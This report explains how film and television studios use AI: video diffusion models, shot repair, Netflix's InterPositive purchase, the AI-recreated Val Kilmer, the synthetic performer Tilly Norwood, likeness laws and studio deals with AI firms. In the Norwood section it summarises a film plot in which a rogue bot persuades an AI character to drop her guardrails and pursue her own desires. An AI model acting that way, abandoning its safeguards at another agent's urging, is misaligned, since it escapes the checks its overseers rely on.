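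The system AWS built for Fox includes an editor for trimming, splitting, merging and deleting clips, according to AWS News Feed's *How AWS Built a Live AI-Powered Vertical Video Capability for Fox Sports* (2026), although AWS's marketing, quoted by ProVideo Coalition, describes a process needing "no human intervention". Ricardo Perez-Selsky of Fox Sports told Streaming Media that the first results were "a little choppy, a little rough" and that they improved with further training. The analysis adds a delay of six to ten seconds for live matches. A company working on a 20-year-old sitcom doesn't have to work that fast and has time to check every cut.

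### What is routine in late 2026

Fox now routinely uses AI to crop video into a vertical format; AWS reported in June that Fox had put the system into use. AI-assisted subtitling and sound repair are probably routine across much of the business, as are AI script summaries at agencies and small producers. Netflix and Amazon now commonly use AI-generated images for planning, but it is less clear that this is normal at the older studios.

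Lip-synced dubbing is still experimental, with one series on Prime Video, and Amazon described its AI-aided dubbing as a pilot. Some people use tools that score scripts or write whole drafts, but there is little evidence that these tools judge or write well enough for a studio to rely on them. Automatic scheduling and budgeting may be more common than public reports show, since productions have no particular reason to announce that they use them.

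The routine tools mostly do one small job whose result a person can check quickly. Lai (2026), in *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen*, argues that studios struggle to go further because decades of mergers have left them with separate systems and a lot of work that people must pass along by hand. Lai works for Google Cloud and recommends connecting those systems with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks, so this is partly a sales pitch. But the argument fits the uses that companies have confirmed. For example, an agency can start using AI to summarise scripts without changing how anyone edits a film.

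## How is AI used to make and alter shots?

An AI-made shot is harder to get right than an AI-made subtitle because it has to match the camera footage around it. Viewers will notice if a coat changes colour or the sun jumps across the sky. Many of the techniques film-makers use restrict what the software can do, which leaves less room for such errors.

### How a video model makes a shot

Diffusion models learn by predicting noise, but raw video is too large for this. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second contain about 500m pixels, each with three colour values, or 1.5bn numbers. Most systems therefore compress the clip first. A common design shrinks the height and width eightfold, groups the frames in fours, and stores 16 numbers for each resulting block. That leaves about 31m numbers, one forty-eighth of the original amount. A decoder later turns them back into pictures,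 with some loss of fine detail.

Suppose one of the compressed numbers is 10 and the training program adds noise of 4, making 14. The model receives the 14, the noisy numbers around it and the caption, and estimates the noise. If the estimate is 3, the program adjusts the model's settings slightly so that the next estimate will be closer to 4. The model needs the surrounding numbers to distinguish the noise from the picture. A patch of sky, for example, is mostly smooth, and a wheel that rolls from the left of the picture to the middle will probably reach the right. After a huge number of examples, the model can predict much about how things look and move, although nobody has programmed any laws of physics into it.

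The software makes a new clip by removing noise gradually, often over dozens of rounds, because the model's first estimate of the noise is poor. Almost any clip could be under the noise at the start, so subtracting the whole estimate at once would leave a blurred average of many possible clips. Each round gives the model a clearer picture to work from. The early rounds set the broad layout, such as the height of the horizon, and the later ones set fine details such as bricks and hair.

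Many systems give the written prompt more influence by making one estimate with it and one without it, then exaggerating the difference. If the estimate is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, and the user sets the strength to 5, the software uses 2 + 5 × (3 − 2) = 7. A higher strength makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but can make the picture garish.

The model processes all the frames of a short clip together and compares patches of one frame with patches of the others, so a wall usually keeps its colour throughout the clip. The model doesn't make these comparisons between clips it generates separately, so the wall's colour may change from one clip to the next.

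Users can also supply a still image, which the software can keep as the first frame while it generates what follows. If they supply footage, the software can add a moderate amount of noise to it, so that the large shapes survive but the details change, or it can regenerate only a marked area. It can also copy the footage's movement but not its images. *Video Motion Transfer with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a method that works out how each patch of a clip moves from frame to frame, then steers the removal of noise so that a new clip moves in the same way. One of the new clips shows an astronaut walking on the moon. The method works with an existing model, so nobody has to train a new one for each movement.

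### Why productions usually start from filmed footage

A written prompt is a poor way to specify a shot. "A man walks into a bar" leaves open the lens, the camera height, the man's speed and which hand he opens the door with. *Video Production with Generative AI* argues that users need to know the basic language of cinematography to get what they want from a video model.

That only helps if the model was trained on the same language. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with more than 100 professional film-makers and blame training captions that lack precise film vocabulary, according to a summary on the technology site daily.dev. They listed about 200 elements, such as shot size, camera movement and type of focus. A model drafts a caption for each clip, a trained person criticises it, and the model revises it.

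When filmmakers use AI to alter existing footage, the performances, camera movement and direction of the light are already set. In *Young Washington*, for example, Jon Erwin used AI to add a torrent over a trench. The software had to generate the water, but the ground, daylight and cast were already in the footage.

The older way to make that river is to simulate it. Scanline, an effects company that Netflix owns, won a technical Academy Award for its fluid simulation software, Flowline, according to Netflix's *Bringing the Best in VFX and Virtual Production Together as Eyeline*. A simulation calculates how water flows around obstacles, so an artist can raise the speed a little and keep the same river. A generative model produces images that look like water, which may be enough for a few seconds on screen. With either method, the water is hardest to get right where it touches something real,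 such as a bank or a boot.

Some productions film the actors and generate nearly everything else. For Doug Liman's film *Bitcoin*, the cast performed on a stage while Acme Studios used AI to create the locations and lighting, according to *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, from the Russian film site Фильм Про. About 150 AI specialists worked on these elements. Erwin's AI unit, Innovative Dreams, combines generative tools with LED screens at a studio in southern California. An LED screen behind or around the actors casts some of the scene's light onto their faces during filming. If artists add the background later, they have to make the light on the faces match it.

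*Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of the techniques behind recent AI-driven films, found that filmmakers increasingly mix real footage with generated elements.

### The main operations

Most of this work begins with separating a person from the background. In the older method, called rotoscoping, an artist traces the actor's outline through the shot, which has 240 frames if it lasts ten seconds. With newer software, the artist marks the actor in one frame and the program tracks the outline through the rest. This produces a matte, a map that gives each pixel a value of 1 for the actor, 0 for the background or something in between for hair and blurred edges. If a pixel is 40% hair, and the hair has a brightness of 50 and the new background 200, the combined pixel should have a brightness of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = 140. Wispy hair is difficult because the filmed pixel already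 contains some of the old background, which the software has to subtract. Cutting out the actor generates no new imagery, but it lets artists change the background without altering the performance.

To remove an object, such as a safety wire, the artist marks it and the software fills the gap. If the camera or the object moves, other frames may show what was behind the object, and the software can copy that. Otherwise it has to generate the missing background. It should also remove the object's shadow and reflection, and sometimes its effects on other things. For example, if an artist erases a hand holding a cup, the cup should fall. Netflix has released a free model called VOID that is meant to erase objects while keeping the physics believable, according to CineTech AI Insights' news digest *Netflix confirmed acquisition of InterPositive AI (~$600M)*. The digest includes no test of how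 well the model works.

In set extension, the crew builds part of a set, such as the ground floor of a palace, and the software adds the rest. This is fairly easy when the camera is still, but when it moves, near and far parts of the palace have to shift by different amounts, and a flat picture of a tower will look like painted cardboard. One solution is to lay the generated picture over a simple three-dimensional model and use ordinary effects software to calculate the movement.

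Effects artists have long made crowds by filming a few hundred extras in different seats and combining the takes, or by animating digital people. Generative software can fill the empty seats using the filmed extras as a guide. It works well for distant crowds because viewers don't look closely at individual faces. When the crowd is close to the camera, viewers may notice errors, such as two spectators sharing an arm.

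Relighting means making a scene look as if the lamps had been somewhere else. The software has to estimate the shape of everything in the picture, remove the effect of the original light and add the new one. But a single picture may not contain enough information to tell whether a dark patch on a wall is dark paint or a shadow that should move with the lamp.

Editors sometimes find they are missing a shot, such as a brief view of a hand putting a key on a table. If they have a suitable first and last frame, a video model can generate the frames between them. Small movements are easiest. When something moves a long way, there are more possible paths between the two frames, and an object may disappear halfway through.

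Finally, the software can generate a whole shot from a prompt or a still image. Film-makers can use this to show a city before a scene begins, or to depict events that nobody can film. Фильм Про reports that Steven Soderbergh used nearly ten minutes of AI-generated material in a documentary about a John Lennon interview. Such a documentary can show almost any image while a voice plays, so the generated shots don't have to match a set or continue an actor's movement.

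### InterPositive's method

InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, tries to build a model that learns one production's footage well enough to repair it. Affleck described the method's origins in *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Netflix's announcement that it had bought the company. In 2022 he looked at early AI video and thought it handled things like lens distortion and changing light badly. He and a small team then filmed their own training material on a soundstage run like a real production.

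The next step is to describe that material. In December 2025 InterPositive received a patent, with Affleck as the inventor, for training a model to write captions about how a camera operator filmed a shot. *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company* (Follows, 2026) explains that an ordinary vision model might report that a clip contains a dog, whereas this one reports the lens's focal length, the camera's angle and movement, and how much of the picture is in focus.

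A camera operator can make a chair look bigger by moving closer or by zooming in. If the camera starts two metres from the chair and moves one metre closer, the chair doubles in size, but a window that was ten metres away grows by only about 11%. Zooming in from a fixed position enlarges both by the same proportion. The caption "the camera gets closer to a chair" could describe either shot. A model that learns from captions that distinguish the two has a better chance of producing the shot a director asked for.

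InterPositive trains its base model on footage it filmed. A production then feeds its own dailies into that model, creating what TheWrap calls a "mini-model" for that film or series. This is a form of fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of material. The dailies show the actual sets, costumes and faces, so the software has to generate less from scratch when an editor uses it to extend a wall or change the light.

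InterPositive has not explained exactly how it does the fine-tuning. A popular technique leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Suppose one part of the model is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, 16m in all. The developer trains two narrow tables, one 4,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,000, and adds their product to the original table. Together, the narrow tables contain 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. A studio could keep one set of narrow tables for each production and switch between sets.

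Affleck says the first model was meant to handle problems such as missing shots, background replacement and incorrect lighting. Follows adds removing stunt wires and fixing continuity errors, such as a glass that is full in one shot and empty in the next.

Netflix stresses that the tools do not create scenes or actors from a written prompt. That restriction limits what users can ask for, but the software still generates pictures. If it supplies a shot that the crew forgot to film, it has to produce images that no camera recorded, using patterns from earlier examples. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* went further than Netflix and was misleading when it said that the startup was not a generative AI video company at all.

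Affleck also says the models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances", which may be true of the base model. But in a video Netflix released, he said the tool works because it is "trained on the character that the actor has already built", TheWrap reports. Dailies are mostly pictures of actors, and a model that can repair a shot of someone's face must have learnt something about that face. So actors have a reason to ask what happens to the mini-model when the production ends.

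The method has built-in limits. A production has no dailies until it starts filming, so the mini-model can't help much with early planning. It also can't recover details missing from the footage. If the crew only filmed an actor from the left, the right side of the face will be a guess. The base model may also be weak at anything Affleck's team didn't film, because the company chose to use small datasets. Other developers train models on huge collections of internet video, which include many more floods and explosions.

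Patent filings offer some clues about how the company might get more out of limited footage. An earlier Affleck patent covers combining ordinary video with Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so gives the model a three-dimensional map of the set. A related application, now in Netflix's name, covers training the model on a mixture of artificial data, camera and lighting settings, and annotated dailies, and updating it with feedback from real productions. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026) reports that the patent examiner issued a "final" rejection, largely because other people's work made the idea obvious. An applicant can still continue after a final rejection, and the decision has no bearing on whether the method works. The product may be quite different from what the application describes, since an application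 shows what a company wants to stop others from copying.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge InterPositive's product. Someone who regularly works with AI start-ups told TheWrap they had never heard of the company before Netflix bought it. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said at the time that the product was not yet a "ready to go tool for every production". Jorquera, an interviewee in TVBEurope's *AI in virtual production*, calls the purchase a strong signal but says it doesn't make AI film-making tools "suddenly mature".

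By October Affleck had used AI on *Animals*, a Netflix thriller he directed and starred in. The film is about a Los Angeles mayoral candidate whose son is kidnapped, so it isn't an obvious showcase for effects. Affleck said AI had helped with many things, mainly in post-production, but he refused to list them because that would be like a magician telling the audience about the second rabbit under the table, according to Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*. His refusal is reasonable for a director, but it is frustrating for anyone who wants to know what the technology can do. It is also unclear how much of the work used InterPositive's own tools.

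### What AI made in Netflix's named productions

The best-known example is the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, Netflix's Argentine science-fiction series. The film-makers wanted to show the collapse in Buenos Aires, but they had committed their budget elsewhere and were running out of time, according to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*. They turned to Eyeline Studios, Netflix's virtual production and research unit, which Netflix has since merged with Scanline.

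A building collapse suits generative video because it lasts a few seconds, dust hides many of the details, and few viewers know exactly how a particular block of flats would fall. The Economist calls the collapse shot Netflix's first use of generative AI in film-making. Netflix had already used it for the backgrounds in *The Dog & the Boy*, although that was a short animation and this was a live-action series.

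*The American Experiment* is a five-part documentary series about the founding of the United States, which Netflix Tudum's *The American Experiment Marks The Nation’s 250th Anniversary* (2026) dates to 24 June. Its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage include battles. The series also re-enacts Revolutionary War events, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly stars in Netflix's 'The American Experiment'* (2026). Netflix has not said how many of the 17 minutes started as camera footage, but an obvious approach would be to film a small group of performers in costume and use AI to turn them into an army.

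Netflix has disclosed even less about *Glory* and *Brasil 70*. Its July letter grouped them with *The American Experiment* and gave three examples of what AI had produced across the three productions: enhanced crowds, historical battles and "worldbuilding establishing shots", the wide views that introduce a place. The battles clearly include those in *The American Experiment*, but Netflix did not say which productions used the other effects.

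The crowds probably come at least partly from *Brasil 70*, a series about Brazil's football team. Eyeline recreated stadiums for it and filled them with large digital crowds, according to *Eyeline Studios Reveals the Invisible VFX Behind Netflix’s Brazil 70* (Frei, 2026), a short piece about a behind-the-scenes film. The piece never mentions AI. Effects companies were filling stadiums with digital spectators long before generative AI, so some of these spectators may have been made with older software, and viewers can't tell which.

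According to Netflix, some productions would have had to leave out important shots without AI. This is plausible for *The Eternaut*, which was short of time and money. A director who can have either an AI-generated building collapse or none may accept flaws that a director with a full effects budget would send back.

### What is still difficult

Keeping details consistent between shots is probably the biggest problem. A model compares frames within a clip, but a conversation between two people may need 30 clips. If the software gets a costume right in nine shots out of ten, and the errors are independent, the costume would be right throughout a ten-shot scene at the first attempt only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To improve consistency, film-makers can supply reference pictures, fine-tune a model on the character or build the set in 3D. *Generative AI for Film Creation* treats consistent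 characters, a coherent style and continuous motion as central problems for AI-driven films. Filming real actors in real costumes avoids much of this trouble, which is another reason to start with camera footage.

Generated shots are also hard to control exactly. A director may like everything about a generated street except a door, which should be half a metre to the left. An artist could move the door in a three-dimensional model, but changing the prompt for a generated clip may also change the windows, the weather and the people walking past. Artists can restrict the change to a marked area, but the new door must still match the light and movement around it. They usually generate more takes instead, as van der Velden said a professional clip would need, and choose the best one. This works when many results would be acceptable, but not well when a supervisor wants something specific.

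Resolution matters more in a cinema than on a phone. A standard 4K cinema picture has more than four times as many pixels as a high-definition one. If a video model compares every patch of the picture with every other patch, four times as many patches mean 16 times as many comparisons. Developers therefore often generate a smaller picture and enlarge it with another model. The second model adds detail that was not in the smaller picture, and the pores on a face may shimmer from frame to frame.

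Colour causes a similar problem. An ordinary video file stores 256 levels of each colour, while a professional camera may record 4,096 or more. The extra levels let a colourist brighten a dark room without creating visible bands in the shadows. Some newer generators can export more levels, but a generated shot still has to hold up under the same adjustments as the filmed shots beside it.

Effects artists normally deliver a shot in layers. For a collapsing building, they might keep the masonry, dust, flying glass and background separate, so that a supervisor can ask for less dust shortly before the deadline. A video model usually produces one flat picture. Software can cut a solid object out of it fairly well, but dust is partly transparent, so its pixels also contain whatever is behind it. Artists can generate the dust separately against black and add it themselves, which gives them back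 some control but also some of the work the model had saved them.

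## How is AI used to copy or replace actors?

Unlike generating a building, generating an actor with AI requires someone's permission. Reports about "AI actors" often lump together four practices: changing how an actor looks in a scene the actor performed, copying a living actor, recreating a dead one, and inventing a performer. These practices differ in how much of the acting a person still does and in who can refuse permission.

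### What each practice needs

In Robert Zemeckis's film *Here* (2024), Tom Hanks, then in his sixties, plays a man from his teens to old age. The AI company Metaphysic trained software on old pictures of Hanks and used it to put his younger face over his present one. In a common version of this method, one part of a model reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers describing the expression, the angle of the head and the light. Two other parts learn to rebuild a face from those numbers, one producing the older face and the other the younger. To change a shot, the software reduces the older face to numbers, then uses the second of these parts to build the younger face from them. The actor still performs the whole scene, and when he smiles, the younger face smiles in the same frame. Netflix also used AI to make characters look younger in *Happy Gilmore 2*. The person most likely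 to lose work is a younger actor who might have played the character in a flashback.

To make a digital replica of a living actor, a company needs pictures from many angles and in different light, or recordings of the voice. The replica may still depend on a human performance. In voice conversion, which was used for the Hungarian dialogue in *The Brutalist*, the timing and emotion come from the person who speaks the line. Text-to-speech software generates the timing and emotion too. James Earl Jones, then 91, let Respeecher use his old recordings to recreate Darth Vader's voice for the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* (2022). A living actor can negotiate or refuse such a deal.

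To recreate a dead actor, film-makers have to use existing pictures and recordings, but someone else can supply the acting. *Alien: Romulus* (2024) gave an android the face of Ian Holm, who died in 2020, while another actor, Daniel Betts, provided the facial and vocal performance.

A synthetic performer can be made without pictures of any particular person. Its creators use a general model to generate faces until they like one, then use pictures of that face as a reference to keep it consistent between shots. A real actor can supply the movements, or the software can generate them from a written prompt. Because the character doesn't copy an identifiable person, no particular person has to agree to it.

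### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

*As Deep as the Grave* is an independent film about Ann and Earl Morris, archaeologists who worked in Arizona in the 1920s. Its writer and director, Coerte Voorhees, designed the part of Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, for Val Kilmer. Kilmer signed on, but throat cancer forced him to withdraw at the last minute. He died of pneumonia in April 2025, aged 65, without having filmed a scene.

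The production began shooting in New Mexico in autumn 2020, during the pandemic. According to Newsday (2026), the film-makers left the character out rather than recast him, and later realised that the story needed him. In an interview in *As Deep as the Grave*, an article on the film critic Emanuel Levy's website, Voorhees said that by then they couldn't afford to film again, adding, "We're not a big studio film."

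Voorhees used AI because he lacked money, but that only partly explains why he used Kilmer's face. The same software could have produced a priest who looked like a consenting living actor or like nobody in particular. Voorhees also chose Kilmer because Kilmer had wanted the part and his family kept saying how important the film was to him. The famous face also brought a great deal of publicity to a small film that was still looking for a distributor.

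Kilmer's estate gave permission, and the producers paid it an undisclosed sum. Voorhees said Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack, were enthusiastic. In a statement reported by AP (2026), Mercedes said her father had always looked at new technologies "with optimism". The film-makers say they followed SAG-AFTRA's rules. Under the union's guidance, if a performer did not consent to a replica before dying, the producer must get consent from an authorised representative or the union.

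Kilmer's own consent is less clear. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, writes that he approved the performance, but the published evidence is weaker than that. Kilmer agreed to act in the film, and he had worked with the AI company Sonantic to recreate his speaking voice after cancer treatment damaged it. He called the result "an incredibly special gift". But welcoming software that helped him speak doesn't necessarily mean he agreed to let AI act for him after his death. His family knew him and may well be right about what he would have wanted, but they were also being paid.

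Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, asks whether such a recreation could harm Kilmer himself. Many people think we can wrong the dead by breaking a promise to them, even though a dead actor can't be embarrassed by a bad performance. Actors also spend their careers choosing which parts to be remembered for. Anyone who thinks the dead can be wronged has reason to care what both Kilmer and his heirs agreed to.

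The film-makers used pictures of a younger Kilmer, many of them from his family, and footage from his last years. They needed both because the character appears at several ages, including in a scene set in 1889, more than 30 years before the main story. They also used his voice, including as it sounded after his treatment. Producer John Voorhees, the director's brother, said this suited the part because Father Fintan has tuberculosis. The Vladar Company's *As Deep As The Grave*, an account by one of the co-producers, describes a mixture of archive footage, AI reconstruction and voice technology. The film-makers have said much less about who, if anyone, acted out the movements and spoke the lines for the software to copy than about these materials, so it is hard to judge how much of the performance a person gave. Coerte Voorhees would not call it a Val Kilmer performance, saying instead that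 "Val Kilmer influenced this performance."

Kilmer's screen time has changed as the film has got shorter. In April, Voorhees put it at one hour and 17 minutes. In August, Sempere (2026), in *As deep as the grave*, reported for Catalonia's public broadcaster that Kilmer appeared for nearly an hour of a three-hour film. According to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*, Voorhees was still cutting the film in December from a reported four and a half hours. If the April figure referred to that long version, Kilmer appeared in about 29% of it, compared with about a third of the three-hour version. Either way, it is a major role, much longer than the few minutes of AI footage in most of the productions that studios have named.

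Many people disliked the idea of recreating Val Kilmer with AI before they had seen the character move. Consequence's *AI-Resurrected Val Kilmer Stars in New Movie As Deep as the Grave* responded to the first image in March with the words "unspeakable horrors". The film-makers showed a trailer on 15 April at CinemaCon, a trade convention in Las Vegas. It ends with Father Fintan saying, "Don't fear the dead and don't fear me."

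On 2 December they presented a three-minute clip at a Reuters conference, and Coerte Voorhees said that, like *Avatar* and *Star Wars*, it showed audiences something they had never seen before. The clip is a fairly demanding test because Kilmer's character appears half-naked in daylight, fights, speaks and is shown in close-up. Outlaw found none of the usual signs of AI, such as extra fingers, and quoted viewers who said they "would not have known the difference". Another viewer thought it looked impressive but found the acting "empty and soulless", and The A.V. Club called the clip a hollow mimic.

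These views come from people who chose to comment on a clip that the producers chose to release. They knew it was AI, which may have made them more likely to find it soulless. Three good minutes don't show whether the performance would stay convincing for an hour, opposite human actors and in a cinema.

The film featuring an AI-generated Val Kilmer has not been released yet. In the spring, the producers hoped to release it in 2026. They now expect to release it in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

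### Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, a former actor, runs Particle6, a British studio that makes films and television with AI. Her team went through about 2,000 versions of the AI actor Tilly Norwood before presenting the character in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. CBS adds that the team gradually taught Norwood to act, though people write the prompts, run the software and pick the takes they like.

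The dispute began in September 2025, when van der Velden told an industry event in Zurich that talent agents were interested in representing Norwood. She had also talked of making the character the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. According to The Next Web's *Netflix used AI in 300 shows*, SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a program that its developers had trained on the work of countless performers "without permission or compensation".

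The union did not identify the performers or the films, but its claim is plausible. A model can't generate convincing human expressions without learning from footage of people, and few developers of video models have asked performers for permission. Copyright law determines whether they needed to ask.

Van der Velden answered that Norwood was a work of art, not a replacement for a human being, and compared AI with animation, puppetry and computer graphics. The comparison is partly fair, since puppeteers are not generally accused of stealing actors' jobs, and animators have always studied how real actors move. But a puppeteer performs every gesture, whereas a video model can supply gestures it learnt from other people's performances. Her answer addressed the fear of replacement but largely did not address the complaint about training.

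In a December 2025 interview, Van der Velden again tried to reassure actors, saying that taking their jobs was "absolutely not my plan". In March 2026 her company released a music video in which Norwood sings about the backlash. She said people were taking the character "far too seriously".

On 6 July Particle6 announced that Norwood would play the lead in a feature film, *Misaligned*. *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'* (Stein, 2026) describes it as the character's first leading role in a major production. In the comedy-drama, set in a digital world called the Tillyverse, a rogue bot persuades Tilly, an AI being, to drop her guardrails and develop desires of her own. According to the synopsis in ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026), she becomes more famous as she becomes more human, and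 grows ashamed that her existence "has been built on the whole of humanity". Particle6 has thus given the character a concern close to the union's complaint.

WSB-TV's *AI ‘actress,’ Tilly Norwood, cast in film ‘Misaligned’* (2026) and reports from other outlets present Norwood's role as a casting decision, which is a little misleading. The company that owns the character is making the film, so no outside producer chose Norwood over human candidates. The role also depends on Norwood being artificial. Particle6 calls the film a hybrid made by people and AI, and says that Hollywood directors, costume designers and composers have approached the company to learn about AI production. The film was in early development in July, and as of December 2026 Norwood has yet to appear in a feature film.

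### The law on likeness

Two California laws passed in 2024 came into force at the start of 2025. The first, AB 2602, cancels some contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. It cancels such a clause only if the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union with an agreement on replicas represented the performer in the deal.

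If an extra with no lawyer or union signs a form allowing a company to use "my likeness, by any technology, for ever", the company can't rely on that clause to put a replica of the extra in its next film. The clause could stand if the form described that film and the replica's part in it, however low the pay. The law therefore protects people from unknowingly signing away their likeness, but leaves the price to bargaining. For most actors in studio films, the union contract matters more.

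The second law, AB 1836, covers dead performers. California had long given heirs control over a dead celebrity's likeness in advertising and merchandise, but it largely exempted films. Now anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film without the heirs' consent owes them $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The right lasts for 70 years after death. The law exempts satire, news and some other uses. It also exempts documentaries and biographical films that show the dead person as himself, provided they don't present the replica as a genuine recording. That exemption would not cover a film that casts the dead person in a new role, as *As Deep as the Grave* does with Kilmer. A large studio can easily afford $10,000, so the risk of a bigger claim and a public dispute with the family is probably a stronger deterrent.

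New York has a similar rule on contracts, also in force since the start of 2025. Its law on dead performers dates from 2021 and protects them for 40 years after death if they lived in the state when they died. In December 2025 the state strengthened that law's requirement for consent from heirs or executors. Some other states give heirs little or no protection, so what the family controls can depend on where the actor lived at the time of death.

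The NO FAKES bill would give everyone, famous or not, a national right to control realistic computer-made copies of their voice and appearance. A living adult could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement describing the uses. Heirs could keep the right for ten years after death and, if they went on using it, renew it until up to 70 years after death. Websites would have to take down unauthorised replicas after a complaint. Actors and studios support the bill, but digital-rights groups fear that websites would remove lawful parody to be safe. Senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but it has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

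These laws do little about Norwood because they protect identifiable people, and someone whose face was one of thousands used to create a character has no obvious claim. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, has said she believes the character's makers used her likeness, which Particle6 denies. If she could prove a close enough resemblance, the law might treat Norwood as a replica.

### Who has been replaced so far

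The Economist found little evidence in August that AI was about to replace human film stars, and the Norwood and Kilmer cases don't contradict that. Audiences often choose a film because they like someone in it, and a studio can send that person to a premiere or a chat show. Kilmer's case is consistent with this, since the producers wanted a face that people already knew. But a living actor may have lost a large part as a result, because Voorhees said that he would normally have recast the role.

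The Economist also noted that makers of Chinese micro-dramas increasingly use AI instead of actors. These serials are cheap and quick to make, and few people watch them for a particular star, so producers lose less by dropping the cast. For the same reason, unknown actors in low-budget American productions are at greater risk of being replaced than stars like Tom Hanks.

Background actors are easier to replace with AI than leads because viewers barely look at them. A film-maker who generates a crowd of invented people doesn't need the scans that extras objected to in 2023, so consent laws don't protect extras from being replaced this way. Netflix has confirmed using AI to enhance crowds but has not said how many days of work that saved or whether it would otherwise have hired more people.

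Voice actors are vulnerable for a different reason, since the software only has to get the sound right. Neither of Amazon's dubbing projects shows that anyone lost a job. Amazon says the titles in its trial would not otherwise have been dubbed, and it hired voice actors for *Maxton Hall*. But an actor who dubs minor characters in old series still has good reason to worry, because a company may save money by using a synthetic voice and few viewers will ask who supplied it.

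## Who owns and pays for the tools?

Studios get AI tools by buying a developer, forming a partnership with one, or renting a general model that other customers also use. The choice affects who handles a film's unreleased footage. A studio that owns the software can run it on computers it controls, while one that rents a model online usually has to send footage to the supplier and rely on a contract to stop the supplier from keeping it or training on it. Partners can set their own terms for footage, which they seldom publish.

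Renting AI tools costs the least up front. In May 2025, Google charged $250 a month for the top tier of its AI tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway*. At that price, subscriptions for 100 artists would have cost a studio $300,000 a year, though heavy professional use may well cost more.

But a studio that rents a model has no say over what the developer trained it on. The Los Angeles Times reported that the older studios were worried about the legal risk of using models trained on copyrighted work. Dan Neely, whose start-up Vermillio helps companies protect their intellectual property, told the newspaper that users could get such models to replicate that work "pretty easily". The supplier can also withdraw the product. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora in March 2026, and its deal to license Disney's characters collapsed.

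### Netflix and InterPositive

Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, whose software learns from a production's own footage how to repair its shots. Netflix did not give a price. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported that Netflix had paid somewhat less than $600 million in cash, and that InterPositive's owners would get more if the company met performance targets.

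Netflix appears to have paid about $587m, all in cash, for InterPositive. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the American financial regulator, records an acquisition for that amount in March. The filing does not name the company, but the date fits, and both AFP and TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* give $587m as InterPositive's price.

This was a lot of money for a small company. *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the staff at about a dozen, while *Netflix acquires Affleck's InterPositive* (Roseveare, 2026) put it at 16. On the higher count, Netflix paid about $37m per employee. It got the whole team, the patents, the training footage, and Affleck as a senior adviser. Affleck's name may also have been valuable, since a famous director can recommend AI to other directors more convincingly than a software engineer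 can.

Netflix could easily afford the purchase. In the same quarter it received $2.8bn because Warner Bros. Discovery had abandoned an agreed merger with Netflix for one with Paramount. In April Netflix (2026) told shareholders that content was its "single largest area of spend" and that generative AI could make that spending more effective. The purchase price is about 3% of a $20bn annual content budget, so the tools wouldn't have to save much to pay for themselves. But they would have to work on a lot of productions, and they weren't ready for that when Netflix bought them.

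Netflix owns InterPositive, so it can decide what InterPositive's models learn from. According to EMARKETER's *Netflix’s InterPositive AI deal favors optimization over automation*, the company doesn't train on content without consent. That is more reassuring for other studios than for actors, because the consent could come from whoever owns the footage and not from the people in it. Affleck looks forward to giving the "broader creative community" access to what the team builds. If that includes productions for other studios, those studios may hesitate to put unreleased footage into software Netflix owns.

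### A24, Lionsgate and their partners

In A24's case, the technology company paid the studio. On 22 June 2026 A24 and Google DeepMind announced a research partnership, and Google said it had "made an investment in A24" without naming a sum. TheWrap reported that the investment was about $75m and tied to the AI work. At the $3.5bn valuation from A24's last funding round, in 2024, that would give Google about 2% of the company, too little to control it.

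A24's agreement with Google lasts several years and isn't exclusive, so A24 can work with other AI companies and Google with other studios. A24 gets access to DeepMind's data, but Google does not get access to A24's film library. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that it did not cover intellectual property or training data and that film-makers would keep full creative control.

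Google does get advice, because DeepMind's researchers will work alongside A24's film-makers and learn which features they want and where the tools fail. This could be more useful to Google than another few hundred films, because it already has plenty of video but few chances to watch a good director reject a shot and explain why. Google can presumably use those lessons in products it sells to A24's competitors. The companies have left much undecided, since Google expects the goals and technical results to "evolve over time".

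Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, partnered with the AI video company Runway in September 2024 to use Runway's tools for storyboards, previsualisation and finished shots. Runway was also to train a custom model on Lionsgate's library, which now has more than 20,000 titles. A Verge column reposted in techyes' *Hollywood ai stepback* reported that even the entire library was too small for the model to produce usable output.

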